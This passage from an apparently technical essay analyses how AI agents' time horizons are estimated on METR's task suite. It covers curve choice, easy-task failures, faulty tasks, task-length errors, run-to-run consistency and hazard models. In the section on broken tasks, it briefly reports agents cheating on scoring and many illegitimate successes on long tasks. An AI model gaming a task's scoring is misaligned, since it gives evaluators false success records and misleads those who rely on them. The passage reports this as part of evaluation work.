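The tail contributes little to a score. For the example agent from the previous section, with its 10-hour median, the Weibull predicts a 0.76% failure rate on a one-minute task, nearly twice the log-logistic's 0.40%. If the log-logistic is right, this error worsens the Weibull's log score by only about 0.001 points per run on average. Predicting a 52.3% chance of success on a task where the true chance is 50% would worsen the score by the same amount. On squared error, the Weibull's penalty is no larger than the penalty for predicting 50.4% on that task.

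Errors of two percentage points are common in any of these fits around 50%, where METR's suite has many tasks. A curve can therefore score better overall because it is slightly more accurate there, even if its predicted failure rate on short tasks is wrong by a factor of two. A curve that is right about short tasks can also score worse because of a small bump near 50%.

The shortest tasks also provide fewer separate tests than their number suggests. METR's suite has 66 single-step questions, but they all fall into five families in Zhao's breakdown of the older data. Barry left out one family at a time, so he tested the shortest tasks only about five times per agent. An unusual family, or one with a faulty scoring program, could easily hide a difference between two curves.

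A test can focus on one part of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian's score for the 80% horizon, for example, penalizes a curve 0.8 points for every failure on a task shorter than that horizon and 0.2 points for every success on a longer one. The two penalties balance at the length where the agent actually succeeds 80% of the time, so a curve with its 80% horizon there has the lowest expected penalty. A version for the 99% horizon would use penalties of 0.99 and 0.01.

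For the agent in the example, the Weibull and the log-logistic would score differently only on tasks between their 99% horizons of 1.5 and 2.9 minutes, so no other tasks in the suite would help choose between them. Nguyen and Fithian found the score at any single level so noisy that they averaged it over a window of ten percentage points. A window that wide around 99% would extend past 100%.

The curves are hard to tell apart in the long-task tail because the suite behind these comparisons stops at about 30 hours, where the log-logistic predicts a 28% success rate for the example agent and the Weibull 22%. At 100 hours the predictions are 12% and 3%, so a modest number of tasks that long would be enough to distinguish the curves. If the agent completed a single 1,000-hour task, that would all but rule out its Weibull curve, which predicts a one in 51 million chance of success. Kinniment and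 colleagues have since reported results on newer and harder tasks, but none of the comparisons described here includes them.

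## How do failures on easy tasks and errors in the data bend the curve?

Comparing curves fitted to METR's data relies on the recorded scores and task lengths, some of which are wrong. A few failures on easy tasks can also change a fitted slope considerably.

### Why easy failures carry so much weight

METR fits its curves by maximum likelihood, which means it picks the *h* and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. In effect, each run adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gives its result. The penalty for a failure is 0.7 where the curve predicts 50% success, 2.3 where it predicts 90% and 6.9 where it predicts 99.9%. The penalty has no upper limit, and on short tasks the log-logistic curve predicts success rates very close to 100%.

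In METR's March 2026 note, Barry describes an agent that succeeds only 90% of the time on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%. Over ten runs with one failure, the curve's total penalty is 6.9, compared with 3.3 for a curve that predicted 90%. To lower its predictions for very short tasks without ruining the rest of the fit, the log-logistic has to become shallower.

The invented agent from the earlier examples, with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, should fail about 0.4% of one-minute tasks. Suppose its benchmark has equal numbers of one-minute, 2-hour and 10-hour tasks, and it fails 5% of the one-minute tasks but still completes 80% of the 2-hour tasks and 50% of the 10-hour tasks. The best-fitting β drops from 0.86 to 0.50, which raises the 50% horizon to 15 hours and lowers the 80% horizon to 55 minutes. The 99% horizon falls from 2.9 minutes to about 5 seconds.

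The 50% horizon rises because a maximum-likelihood fit of this kind always matches the total number of successes in the data. The shallower curve's prediction for the 2-hour tasks, 73% success, is too low, and the fit balances this with a prediction that is too high for the 10-hour tasks, 55%. If the benchmark also had an equal number of 50-hour tasks, and the agent completed 20% of them, the 50% horizon would be 9.2 hours, close to the true value. The 80% horizon would still fall to just over an hour. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so its strongest agents are closer to the case without the 50-hour tasks.

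Barry tested the effect on real data by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This made Claude Opus 4.6's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, and its 99% horizon, estimated by extending the curves to short tasks, rose from 20 seconds to about four minutes. No other agent's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6's was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

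The single-step questions don't seem to be the main cause. Barry also dropped them altogether, and the horizons changed by less than 10%. The failures that matter most are therefore probably on tasks of one to 15 minutes. However, dropping the questions also removed many successes, so the two tests are hard to compare.

### The penalty that METR removed

The penalty that METR removed in March 2026 had made the curves shallower still. With it, the software didn't maximise the likelihood alone, but the following quantity:

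10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

Statisticians call the second term regularisation. They often use such terms to keep a small data set from producing extreme estimates.

The term applied only to the slope, so the fit still had to predict the right total number of successes. A flattened curve therefore pivoted around the middle of the suite. Strong agents' 50% horizons, which lie to the right of that pivot, moved further right, while weak agents' moved left. The 80% horizons generally fell for both.

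According to Metavert's online overview, *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 12.0 after the correction. The change is small compared with the margin of error, which Cotra (2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the margin covers error in both directions, while the penalty shifted the estimates for all strong agents in the same direction. The penalty term is still in METR's code, with the 10 replaced by 100,000 so that it has no practical effect.

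### Lapses in vision experiments

Vision researchers have long known about the problem of easy failures. They fit S-shaped curves, called psychometric functions, to the share of correct answers that a person gives as a pattern becomes easier to see. People sometimes blink or lose concentration and get even the easiest trials wrong. The usual formula has a term for these errors, the lapse rate λ:

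success rate = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × *F*(*x*)

Here *F* is an ordinary S-curve, *x* is the strength of the pattern and γ is the success rate from guessing. An agent that cannot pass by guessing has a γ of zero, so the formula becomes (1 − λ) × *F*(*x*). A lapse rate of 0.5% is then the same as Barry's 99.5% reliability ceiling.

In *The psychometric function I*, Wichmann and Hill (2001) describe a hypothetical observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials. If the observer blinks on the last trial of the easiest block and guesses wrong, the block's score drops from 100% to 98%. With the extra term, λ, fixed at zero, this one error cuts the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560. Fitting the same data with λ free to vary between 0 and 6% gives a λ of 1.4% and a slope of 1.062.

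They then simulated observers with known curves and lapse rates, using seven different ways of spacing the trials. Fits that ignored lapses underestimated the slope by up to 30%. The bias was about as large with 960 trials as with 120, but the margin of error was smaller, so the larger experiments often gave a wrong answer that looked precise. Fixing λ at a small positive number helped only if that number was within about one percentage point of the truth. One of them had estimated lapse rates from 0 to 5% for a single real observer, a range too wide for any fixed value to stay that close.

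Wichmann and Hill therefore recommended estimating λ along with the other parameters, and found the results essentially unbiased with 480 trials or more. Prins could not replicate this in 2012. He found systematic errors in both the position and the slope of the curve, especially when the experimenter chose each trial based on earlier answers. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, a common cause is that researchers let λ vary when they have hardly any trials in the region where performance levels off.

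Wichmann and Hill found that their estimates of λ itself were poor, because lapses are rare and most of them are indistinguishable from ordinary errors. This didn't bother them, since they wanted the curve's position and slope, but λ is crucial for a 99% horizon. In their example, a single blink could have produced the estimated λ of 1.4%. For an agent, the same estimate would cap success at 98.6%, so no task would be short enough for 99% success.

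### Three remedies and the evidence for a ceiling

Barry tried several ways to limit the influence of failures on easy tasks, including the 99.5% ceiling and least squares, which replaces the logarithmic penalty with the squared difference between the prediction and the result. The table compares the penalty for a single failure under each.

| Success rate predicted by the log-logistic | Log penalty | Log penalty with a 99.5% ceiling | Squared error |
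|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.1 | 1.00 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.00 |

Least squares penalizes a failure almost equally whether the curve predicts 99% or 99.99% success. That keeps such failures from distorting the middle of the curve, but the fit barely distinguishes an agent that fails once in a hundred attempts from one that fails once in ten thousand. Least squares is therefore reasonable for estimating a 50% horizon but poor for estimating a 99% one.

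The third remedy is to give every agent the same slope, which also predicted held-out results best. One agent's failures on easy tasks then have little effect on the slope of its curve. But if most agents sometimes fail easy tasks, the shared slope will be too shallow for all of them.

It is unclear whether agents have a ceiling. Barry took his figure from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts, and said he had not considered the exact value carefully. His ceiling was probably too high to make much difference. For Opus 4.6, the log-logistic implies a 2% failure rate on one-minute tasks with or without a ceiling, and a 99.5% ceiling accounts for only a quarter of that. Estimating the ceiling from the data, as vision researchers do, would be a better test, but it would need many more tasks that are trivially easy for the agent.

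It would also have to rule out the possibility that the short tasks are still somewhat hard for the agent. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts an error as a lapse only if it would persist however strong the stimulus was. Errors on the easiest trials aren't enough, because even those trials may be somewhat hard. By that standard, a failed ten-minute task is not evidence of a ceiling. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a plausible alternative explanation. If a 3-minute task is nearly as hard for an agent as a half-hour one, the agent will fail it surprisingly often, but it could still be almost perfectly reliable on tasks of a few seconds.

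### Broken tasks as a false ceiling

A task can also be impossible to pass because its instructions leave something out or its scoring program rejects correct work. In the data, such tasks look like a ceiling on agents' reliability. In METR's January 2026 clarifications, Kwa points out that success rates on a benchmark with too many of them could level off at 98%. The estimated 99% horizon would then be zero for every agent, even one that never makes a mistake. He concludes that measuring a 99% horizon requires far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty.

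Even if only 1% of tasks are broken, an agent that succeeds on 99% of the sound tasks will score 98%, so its failure rate will appear to be twice what it is. The effect is negligible for an agent that succeeds on half of the sound tasks, whose score drops from 50% to 49.5%. METR's suite has 66 single-step questions, so one broken question among them would by itself produce a failure rate of 1.5%.

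A log-logistic curve would hide broken easy tasks. It has no ceiling below 100%, so it always reaches 99% somewhere, and the broken tasks just make its slope shallow and its 99% horizon extremely short. The pattern of failures can help identify these tasks. A short task that no agent ever passes is worth checking if similar tasks cause no trouble. A genuine lapse is more likely to disappear when the agent tries again.

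METR's revision of its task suite in January 2026 gives some idea of how common faults can be. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, about a third in total, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. Many of these faults would have affected only some runs, so the share of impossible tasks was certainly much smaller than a third. But getting the rate of remaining faults well below 1% is hard for tasks this complicated.

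Faulty scoring can also count failures as successes. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. If METR had not caught them, a true success rate of 42% on those tasks would have looked like 50%. False successes on long tasks flatten the curve, as real ones do, and can therefore lower the 99% horizon.

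### Errors in task lengths

Each task's length, which sets its horizontal position, is uncertain too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated 29% of the task lengths in METR's suite because METR had no usable human times for those tasks. Barry estimated the size of these errors by comparing different people's times on the same task, and experts' estimates with human times where both existed. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of a task's typical time, and about 80% of the experts' estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging four successful attempts by different people halves the error on the logarithmic scale.

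Errors in recorded task lengths distort the curve. If an expert estimates that a 12-hour task takes 3 hours, an agent that fails it seems less reliable on 3-hour tasks than it is, and its 80% horizon falls. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths probably include many overestimates, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. An agent that completes an 8-hour task recorded as 24 hours gets credit for a 24-hour task. This raises the 50% horizons of the strongest agents.

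Nobody can remove the errors without knowing the true lengths, but it is easy to add more. The method known as SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation, uses this to estimate what a fit would have given without any. Barry applied it in three steps:

1. He added random errors to the task lengths, with a variance of *m* times that of the errors already there. He made 200 such data sets for each value of *m*. Single-step questions kept their original lengths.
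2. He refitted the success curve to each data set and described the average change in the horizon with the formula exp(*b* × *m*), where *b* is a number estimated from the simulations.
3. He extended the formula to *m* = −1, where the added variance exactly cancels the original variance. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by exp(−*b*).

For Opus 4.6 and the ordinary log-logistic, the formula implies that doubling the variance would raise the 50% horizon by 57%. Removing the errors would therefore lower the 50% horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raise the 80% horizon by 9%. The table shows Barry's corrections for four fits and the 99% horizons they imply.

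| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon, before and after | 80% horizon, before and after | Implied 99% horizon, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, own slope | 12 h → 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min → 1 h 16 min | 20 s → 71 s |
| Log-logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 h → 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min → 1 h 25 min | 10 s → 60 s |
| Weibull | 11.2 h → 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min → 1 h 14 min | 8 s → 41 s |
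| Log-logistic, shared slope | 8.4 h → 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min → 1 h 30 min | 2 min → 2 min |

The correction reduces the ratio between the longest and shortest of the four 99% horizons from about 15 to about three, so much of the apparent disagreement between these fits may come from errors in the task lengths. These errors affect the shared-slope fit less than the others.

This result is tentative because the correction also extrapolates. When Barry added about as much error as he thought the data already contained, 95% of the simulated 50% horizons lay between no change and an increase of 150%. He could not rule out that the true 50% horizons of leading agents are up to 60% lower than measured, or that their true 80% horizons are up to 50% higher. An error of 50% in the 80% horizon alone would change the 99% horizon almost fourfold.

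Barry also tried the simpler approach of treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. He meant this to be conservative, since he had good reason to think that several of them take at least that long. The 50% horizons of recent agents fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. Exaggerated lengths for the longest tasks are therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the long horizons.

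Leaving out failed human attempts creates a bias in the opposite direction, since someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. This could cancel most of Barry's reduction, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. ErnestScribbler also found that uncertainty about the human times widens the margins of error by only 14%, so the larger danger is a bias that affects many tasks in the same way.

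### How the hardest tasks move the middle

Results on long tasks can pull a 50% horizon away from the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In METR's 2025 data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% (±15 percentage points) of the tasks that take people one to two hours. Its published 50% horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it completed none of the tasks that take two to four hours.

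The log-logistic curve cannot drop from 60% to zero over such a short range of task lengths. The curve implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published horizons predicts 41% success in the middle of the one-to-two-hour range, where the agent achieved 60%, and 26% in the middle of the two-to-four-hour range, where it achieved zero. Going by the success rates alone, the 50% horizon would be close to two hours. But the suite had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and the agent may have failed them as much because of their subject as their length.

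Opus 4.6 shows the reverse, with successes on a few long tasks raising its 50% horizon. That horizon drops by 40% without METR's public tasks, and Barry traced almost all of the drop to the eight-hour problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 completed three of these five problems on every run and a fourth on 86% of runs, while Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0 to 50% on the same four. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the agent had memorised them. He thought the successes were probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems.

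Even if the successes are genuine, they can give a misleading horizon, because a few problems of one kind make up much of what the suite can measure at that length. Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. Very few of its tasks are longer than such an agent's 50% horizon, so failures on easy tasks have the most influence on the slope.

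## Does 80% success mean every task usually works or most tasks always work?

An 80% success rate can describe two different kinds of agent. One has an 80% chance of solving each task. The other always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. If each agent gets one run per task, their results look the same, and so do the horizons and tails estimated from a fitted curve. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two agents, but many published success rates come from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

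### Two agents with the same average

| | Every task works 80% of the time | Four tasks in five always work |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| Two runs both succeed | 64% | 80% |
| Eight runs all succeed | 17% | 80% |
| At least one of two runs succeeds | 96% | 80% |
| At least one of three runs succeeds | 99.2% | 80% |

Most real agents fall somewhere between the two. Let *p* be an agent's success rate on one particular task, and let E stand for an average over tasks. Then:

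all *k* runs succeed: E[*p*^*k*]

at least one of *k* runs succeeds: 1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*k*]

The first quantity is repeated-run success, usually written pass^k. If *S* is the average success rate, pass^k equals *S*^*k* only when every task has the same success probability *p*. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) shows that any variation in *p* between tasks raises pass^k above *S*^*k* and makes retries less useful.

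The correlation between two runs of the same task puts agents on a single scale:

ρ = (E[*p*²] − *S*²) / (*S*(1 − *S*))

It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

The difference matters most for retries. The invented agent from the earlier sections has an 80% horizon of 2 hours and a log-logistic 99% horizon of 2.9 minutes. Suppose its user can recognise a correct result. If every two-hour task has an 80% chance of success on each run, three tries are enough to reach 99%. If the agent always fails the same fifth of those tasks, retrying doesn't help, and the user is still limited to 2.9-minute tasks for 99% success.

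The second agent is better for a job that repeats. A company that gives an agent the same payroll every month has a 7% chance of a year without failures with the first agent and an 80% chance with the second. The company would also find out in the first month whether the second agent can do the job. But running the second agent twice and comparing the answers won't reveal its failures, because it fails both times.

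Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person checks its output, but is unacceptable if it acts alone.

The 99% horizon also means something different for each agent. For the first, it is the task length at which the agent fails any given task once in a hundred runs. For the second, it is the length at which one task in a hundred is too hard for the agent, so the figure depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Running one task a hundred times would measure the first agent's failure rate well, but would show only whether the second agent can do that task.

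### What repeated runs show

Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the agent's runs of a task all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent and the log-logistic curve gave the right success rate for every task, this would happen in about 60% of sets. The 60% is high because many of METR's tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. If agents always succeeded or always failed at each task, the share would be 100%, and the observed 83% is a little over halfway from 60% to 100%.

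An agent that passes every run of a task may still fail it sometimes. For example, an agent with a 90% success rate on a task has a 53% chance of passing six times in a row. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that when every run succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true success rate may be below 100%.

Some of the agreement comes from tasks that are hard for every agent. But even after allowing for each task's general difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian needed a parameter for agreement between one agent's runs, which suggests that agents have their own strengths and weaknesses. Runs might also agree because METR launched them together, under the same server conditions. Zhao found no sign that runs from the same batch agreed more than runs from different batches, though the test would usually have missed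 a modest effect.

Merlet Echavarría's *The reliability gap* (2026) expresses the same pattern as a horizon. According to Zhao, it compares the usual 50% horizon with the task length at which there is a 50% chance that four runs all succeed. The four-run horizon was an average of 2.33 times shorter on METR's older suite and 2.39 times shorter on the enlarged one. For the invented agent, whose 50% horizon is 10 hours, the four-run horizon would be about 4 hours 15 minutes. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, it would be 1 hour 27 minutes.

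Data from outside METR show a similar pattern. In *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), 11 AI models each completed 45 audit documents eight times, using synthetic company records. A document passed only if it met every applicable criterion. The best model passed 69% of single attempts, and it passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 documents (44%). It must therefore have passed 89 of its 200 attempts at the other 25. It failed each of those 25 at least once, so it passed each at most seven times, and the 89 passes must cover at least 13 documents. The model therefore cannot be an always-or-never agent, because it sometimes passed and sometimes failed on those documents.

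Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 AI models five times per task on two benchmarks: GAIA, which tests general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They measured outcome consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task, estimated from the five runs. The measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. They found low consistency across all the models and only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

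Princeton's HAL lists an agent in its *Consistency on GAIA* table with an average success rate of 71.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.70. Rabanser and colleagues corrected their formula for outcome consistency after the preprint. If the table uses the corrected formula, two runs of this agent on the same task both succeed about 62% of the time.

The next table compares the three results with the two extremes. The METR row uses the invented agent on tasks of 4 hours 15 minutes. The correlations in the first two rows assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1.

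| Data | One run succeeds | All runs succeed, if tasks are equally hard | All runs succeed, as observed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, four runs | 68% | 21% | 50% | 0.6 |
| FinancialAuditBench, eight runs | 69% | 5% | 44% | 0.6 |
| GAIA, two runs | 72% | 51% | 62% | 0.5 |

If an agent always succeeded or always failed at each task, its values in the observed and one-run columns would match. All three results fall between the extremes, with correlations slightly above the midpoint. For an agent that averages 80%, a correlation of 0.55 means that two runs at the same task both succeed 73% of the time. Three tries would raise its success rate to about 90%, but reaching 99% would take roughly 100. Retries therefore help, but a practical number of them would rarely turn an 80% agent into a 99% one.

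### Very easy tasks

Those results concern tasks that agents often fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) studied the reliability tail more directly, using questions that take people about a minute. For example, one question is how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 AI models, without tools.

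The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Most of this drop comes from asking four different questions. If the five models had answered each question only once, and failures on different questions were independent, they would have answered every question in a family correctly about 88% of the time. The rest of the drop comes from repeating the questions, which matters more for weaker models. Averaged over all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every run, and half from questions it failed on only some runs.

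Repetition made the least difference to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18. It scored 97.8% on single tries, 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, and 92.4% on whole families. If the 16 tries in a family had been independent, it would have scored only 70% on whole families.

Retries barely helped this model, which failed 2.2% of single tries and would fail four times in a row on 2.1% of questions. Allowing four tries removed about a third to two-fifths of the failures for the other four leading models, and about half for the weakest model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which failed 31% of single tries. The leading models are thus closer to the always-or-never agent on these questions than agents are on longer work.

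A user can learn to be wary of some kinds of task. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting the objects in a picture, accounted for about 73% of wrong answers. Predicting which question within a family a model will fail is much harder. Among the top 12 models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20. When a model failed any question in a family, it usually failed exactly one of the four. Different models also tended to fail the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although reviewers had checked that all four were unambiguous and used the same logic. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found that many agents are sensitive to harmless changes in an instruction's wording.

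The absolute failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on an earlier panel had failed, and individual people answered only 91% of the families' original questions correctly. The pattern of failures is more informative, because it shows that tasks that look alike and take people the same time can still differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model.

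### Typical and average difficulty

Statistical models can represent these differences as *hidden difficulty*, the part of a task's difficulty for an agent that its length doesn't explain. Moss's Bayesian model of METR's data does this. It gives each agent an ability, and each task a difficulty and a discrimination, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

Hidden difficulty was large. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder was as hard as a typical task about 23 times as long.

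An 80% horizon can then mean two things. The *typical* horizon is the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of ordinary difficulty for that length. The *average* horizon, which Moss calls marginal, is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task, including the unusually hard ones. Let *P*(*t*) be the success rate on a typical task of length *t*, and let *z* be a task's hidden difficulty in standard deviations. If discrimination is the same for every task, the average success rate is:

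*S*(*t*) = ∫ *P*(*t* × 4.7^*z*) φ(*z*) d*z*

Here φ is the standard bell curve. The integral runs over all levels of hidden difficulty and weights each by how common it is.

Suppose an agent has a log-logistic *P*, a typical 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes. Its success rate is 34% on a 21-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than usual, and 97% on one that is one standard deviation easier. The harder task lowers the success rate from 80% by 46 percentage points, while the easier one raises it by only 17, because success cannot exceed 100%. The average over all 21-minute tasks is therefore about 70%.

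| Horizon | Typical task | Average over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 min | 60 min |
| 80% | 21 min | 11 min |
| 99% | 1.8 min | 27 s |

The two definitions agree at 50%, where hard and easy tasks cancel out, but diverge towards the reliability tail. The average figure is the relevant one for a user who picks tasks by length alone.

Moss reported a much larger gap for real agents. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 0.8 minutes given earlier is the average 80% horizon, while the typical one is 21 minutes, somewhat longer than METR's 15. Moss attributed this 26-fold gap to hidden difficulty, but a bell curve of hidden difficulty with the spread given above would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of only 3.7, even if every task either always or never worked. The rest most likely comes from discrimination. A task with very low discrimination has a success rate near 50% for weak and strong agents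 alike, so a few such tasks can hold the average below 80% even at short lengths.

### The dispute over METR's 80% horizon

Moss first described METR's figure as roughly a typical horizon, which would make it too optimistic for most users. Kwa replied that it is closer to an average. When METR fits its curve, the data for one-hour tasks include every run of every task of about that length, however hard the task is. METR never estimates what difficulty is normal for a given length, so it cannot calculate a typical horizon.

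Barry agreed. A statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty has to average over those difficulties afterwards, but METR's curve has no term for individual task difficulty. Hidden differences in difficulty make the observed success rates fall more gradually with task length, so the fitted slope is shallower. Moss accepted that METR's figure was not a typical horizon, but doubted that a curve could capture the average without integrating over task difficulty.

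Kwa and Barry's argument is convincing for an 80% horizon, because the curve is fitted to the same success rates that the average describes. It is weaker for a 99% horizon, because averaging a log-logistic curve over hidden difficulty doesn't produce another log-logistic curve, and the mismatch grows towards the tail. In the example above, a log-logistic curve that matches the average horizons at 50% and 80% puts the 99% horizon at 12 seconds, but the integral gives 27 seconds.

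Barry's own model also used the average definition, but only for tasks that people had timed. Its 80% horizons for leading agents were about twice as long as METR's. His choice of data probably explains part of the increase, since his 50% horizons were often longer too, and most of the differences were within the margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's figures were about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for the average.

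Nguyen and Fithian's second model also integrates over hidden difficulty. Like Moss's model, it includes the tasks with estimated lengths, but it gives every task the same discrimination and lets the spread of difficulty change with length. Its success curves for the strongest agents stay close to the log-logistic ones. This suggests that the very short average horizons come from Moss's particular model and are not a general consequence of hidden difficulty.

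Moss expected the gap to shrink in a model that allowed for errors in human times. But the public data include only one length per task, so the result would depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions about those errors. Moss thought this was already true of 80% horizons in general. The choice of definition matters less for Moss's growth forecasts, because typical and average horizons rise at the same rate.

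## Can the way agents fail tell us which tail to expect?

We can't tell from METR's data which curve to extend into the tails, but a theory of how agents fail might help us choose. If every step carries the same risk of failure, the success curve is exponential, and we can calculate the 99% horizon from it. If the risk is concentrated at the start of a task, a Weibull curve with κ below 1 is the natural choice, and the 99% horizon is much shorter than the exponential curve implies. However, agents that fail in very different ways can have exactly the same success curve.

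### The chain of steps

Ord argues for the exponential by assuming that a task is a sequence of steps, that the agent has the same chance of getting each step right whatever happened before, and that one failed step ruins the task. Under these assumptions, an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a two-step task 98% of the time and a 69-step task half the time.

The steps can be unequal, as long as the risk in a stretch of work depends only on its total length. A 60-minute task is then as risky as six 10-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute ones. So an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two, because the second day carries the same risk as the first.

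*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. The paper acknowledges two simplifying assumptions, that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself.

Ord took the good fit of the exponential as indirect evidence that agents rarely recover from mistakes. When the fitted κ values were below 1, he concluded instead that the hazard falls as a task goes on. On this reading, agents that get through the start of a task rarely fail later, perhaps because the hard part is understanding the problem and choosing an approach.

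A falling hazard would change how people should use agents. The invented agent from the earlier sections has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, and its Weibull curve gives 87% success at one hour. If the hazard really falls while the agent works, cutting a ten-hour task into ten one-hour pieces would be a mistake. The agent would go through the first hour, when the hazard is highest, ten times. It would complete all ten pieces only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for the uncut task. If the hazard is constant within the task, cutting it up makes no difference.

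### Two kinds of task

A footnote in Ord's 2025 paper already contained the main objection. Some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and averaging over tasks with different constant hazards makes the overall hazard appear to fall.

Two kinds of task are enough. Suppose four in five tasks are easy for the invented agent, with a half-life of 14 hours 42 minutes, and the rest are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour 21 minutes. The hazard is constant within each kind, at 4.7% per hour on easy tasks and 51% per hour on hard ones.

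| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| 2 hours | 91% | 36% | 80% | 8.9% |
| 5 hours | 79% | 8% | 65% | 5.8% |
| 10 hours | 62% | 0.6% | 50% | 4.8% |

The mixture reproduces the agent's 80% and 50% horizons, and its apparent hazard falls by about two-thirds, even though the hazard within each task stays constant. At ten hours, nearly all of the agent's successes are on easy tasks, so the overall hazard is close to the easy tasks' 4.7%. Demographers have known since the 1970s that death rates in a mixed population can mislead in the same way, because the frailest people die first.

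### What the success curve leaves open

Zhao works out how far this goes for the curves that researchers actually fit. In this model every task has a hidden difficulty *Z*, which multiplies its hazard, and the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

*p* = exp(−*Z* × (*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* is the within-task shape parameter, which is unrelated to the number of runs in pass^k. The hazard falls during a task if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The observed success curve is the average of *p* over all values of *Z*.

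Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with every *k* from β upwards, given a suitable distribution of difficulty, and with no *k* below β. The invented agent has a β of 0.86, so its hazard could fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply during each task and still produce the same success curve. For a Weibull curve, the lower limit on *k* is κ.

A fitted β or κ of 1 or less therefore does not show whether the hazard rises or falls within tasks. For a log-logistic curve, β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for most of METR's agents. If β is above 1, only a rising hazard fits. Even a precise measurement of β or κ could not show that the hazard falls within tasks.

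Differences in task difficulty can make the hazard appear to fall sharply even when it is constant for each task. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and widely varying difficulty, then fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted κ was 0.53, lower than the values that researchers had taken as evidence of a falling hazard in agents.

### What a second run adds

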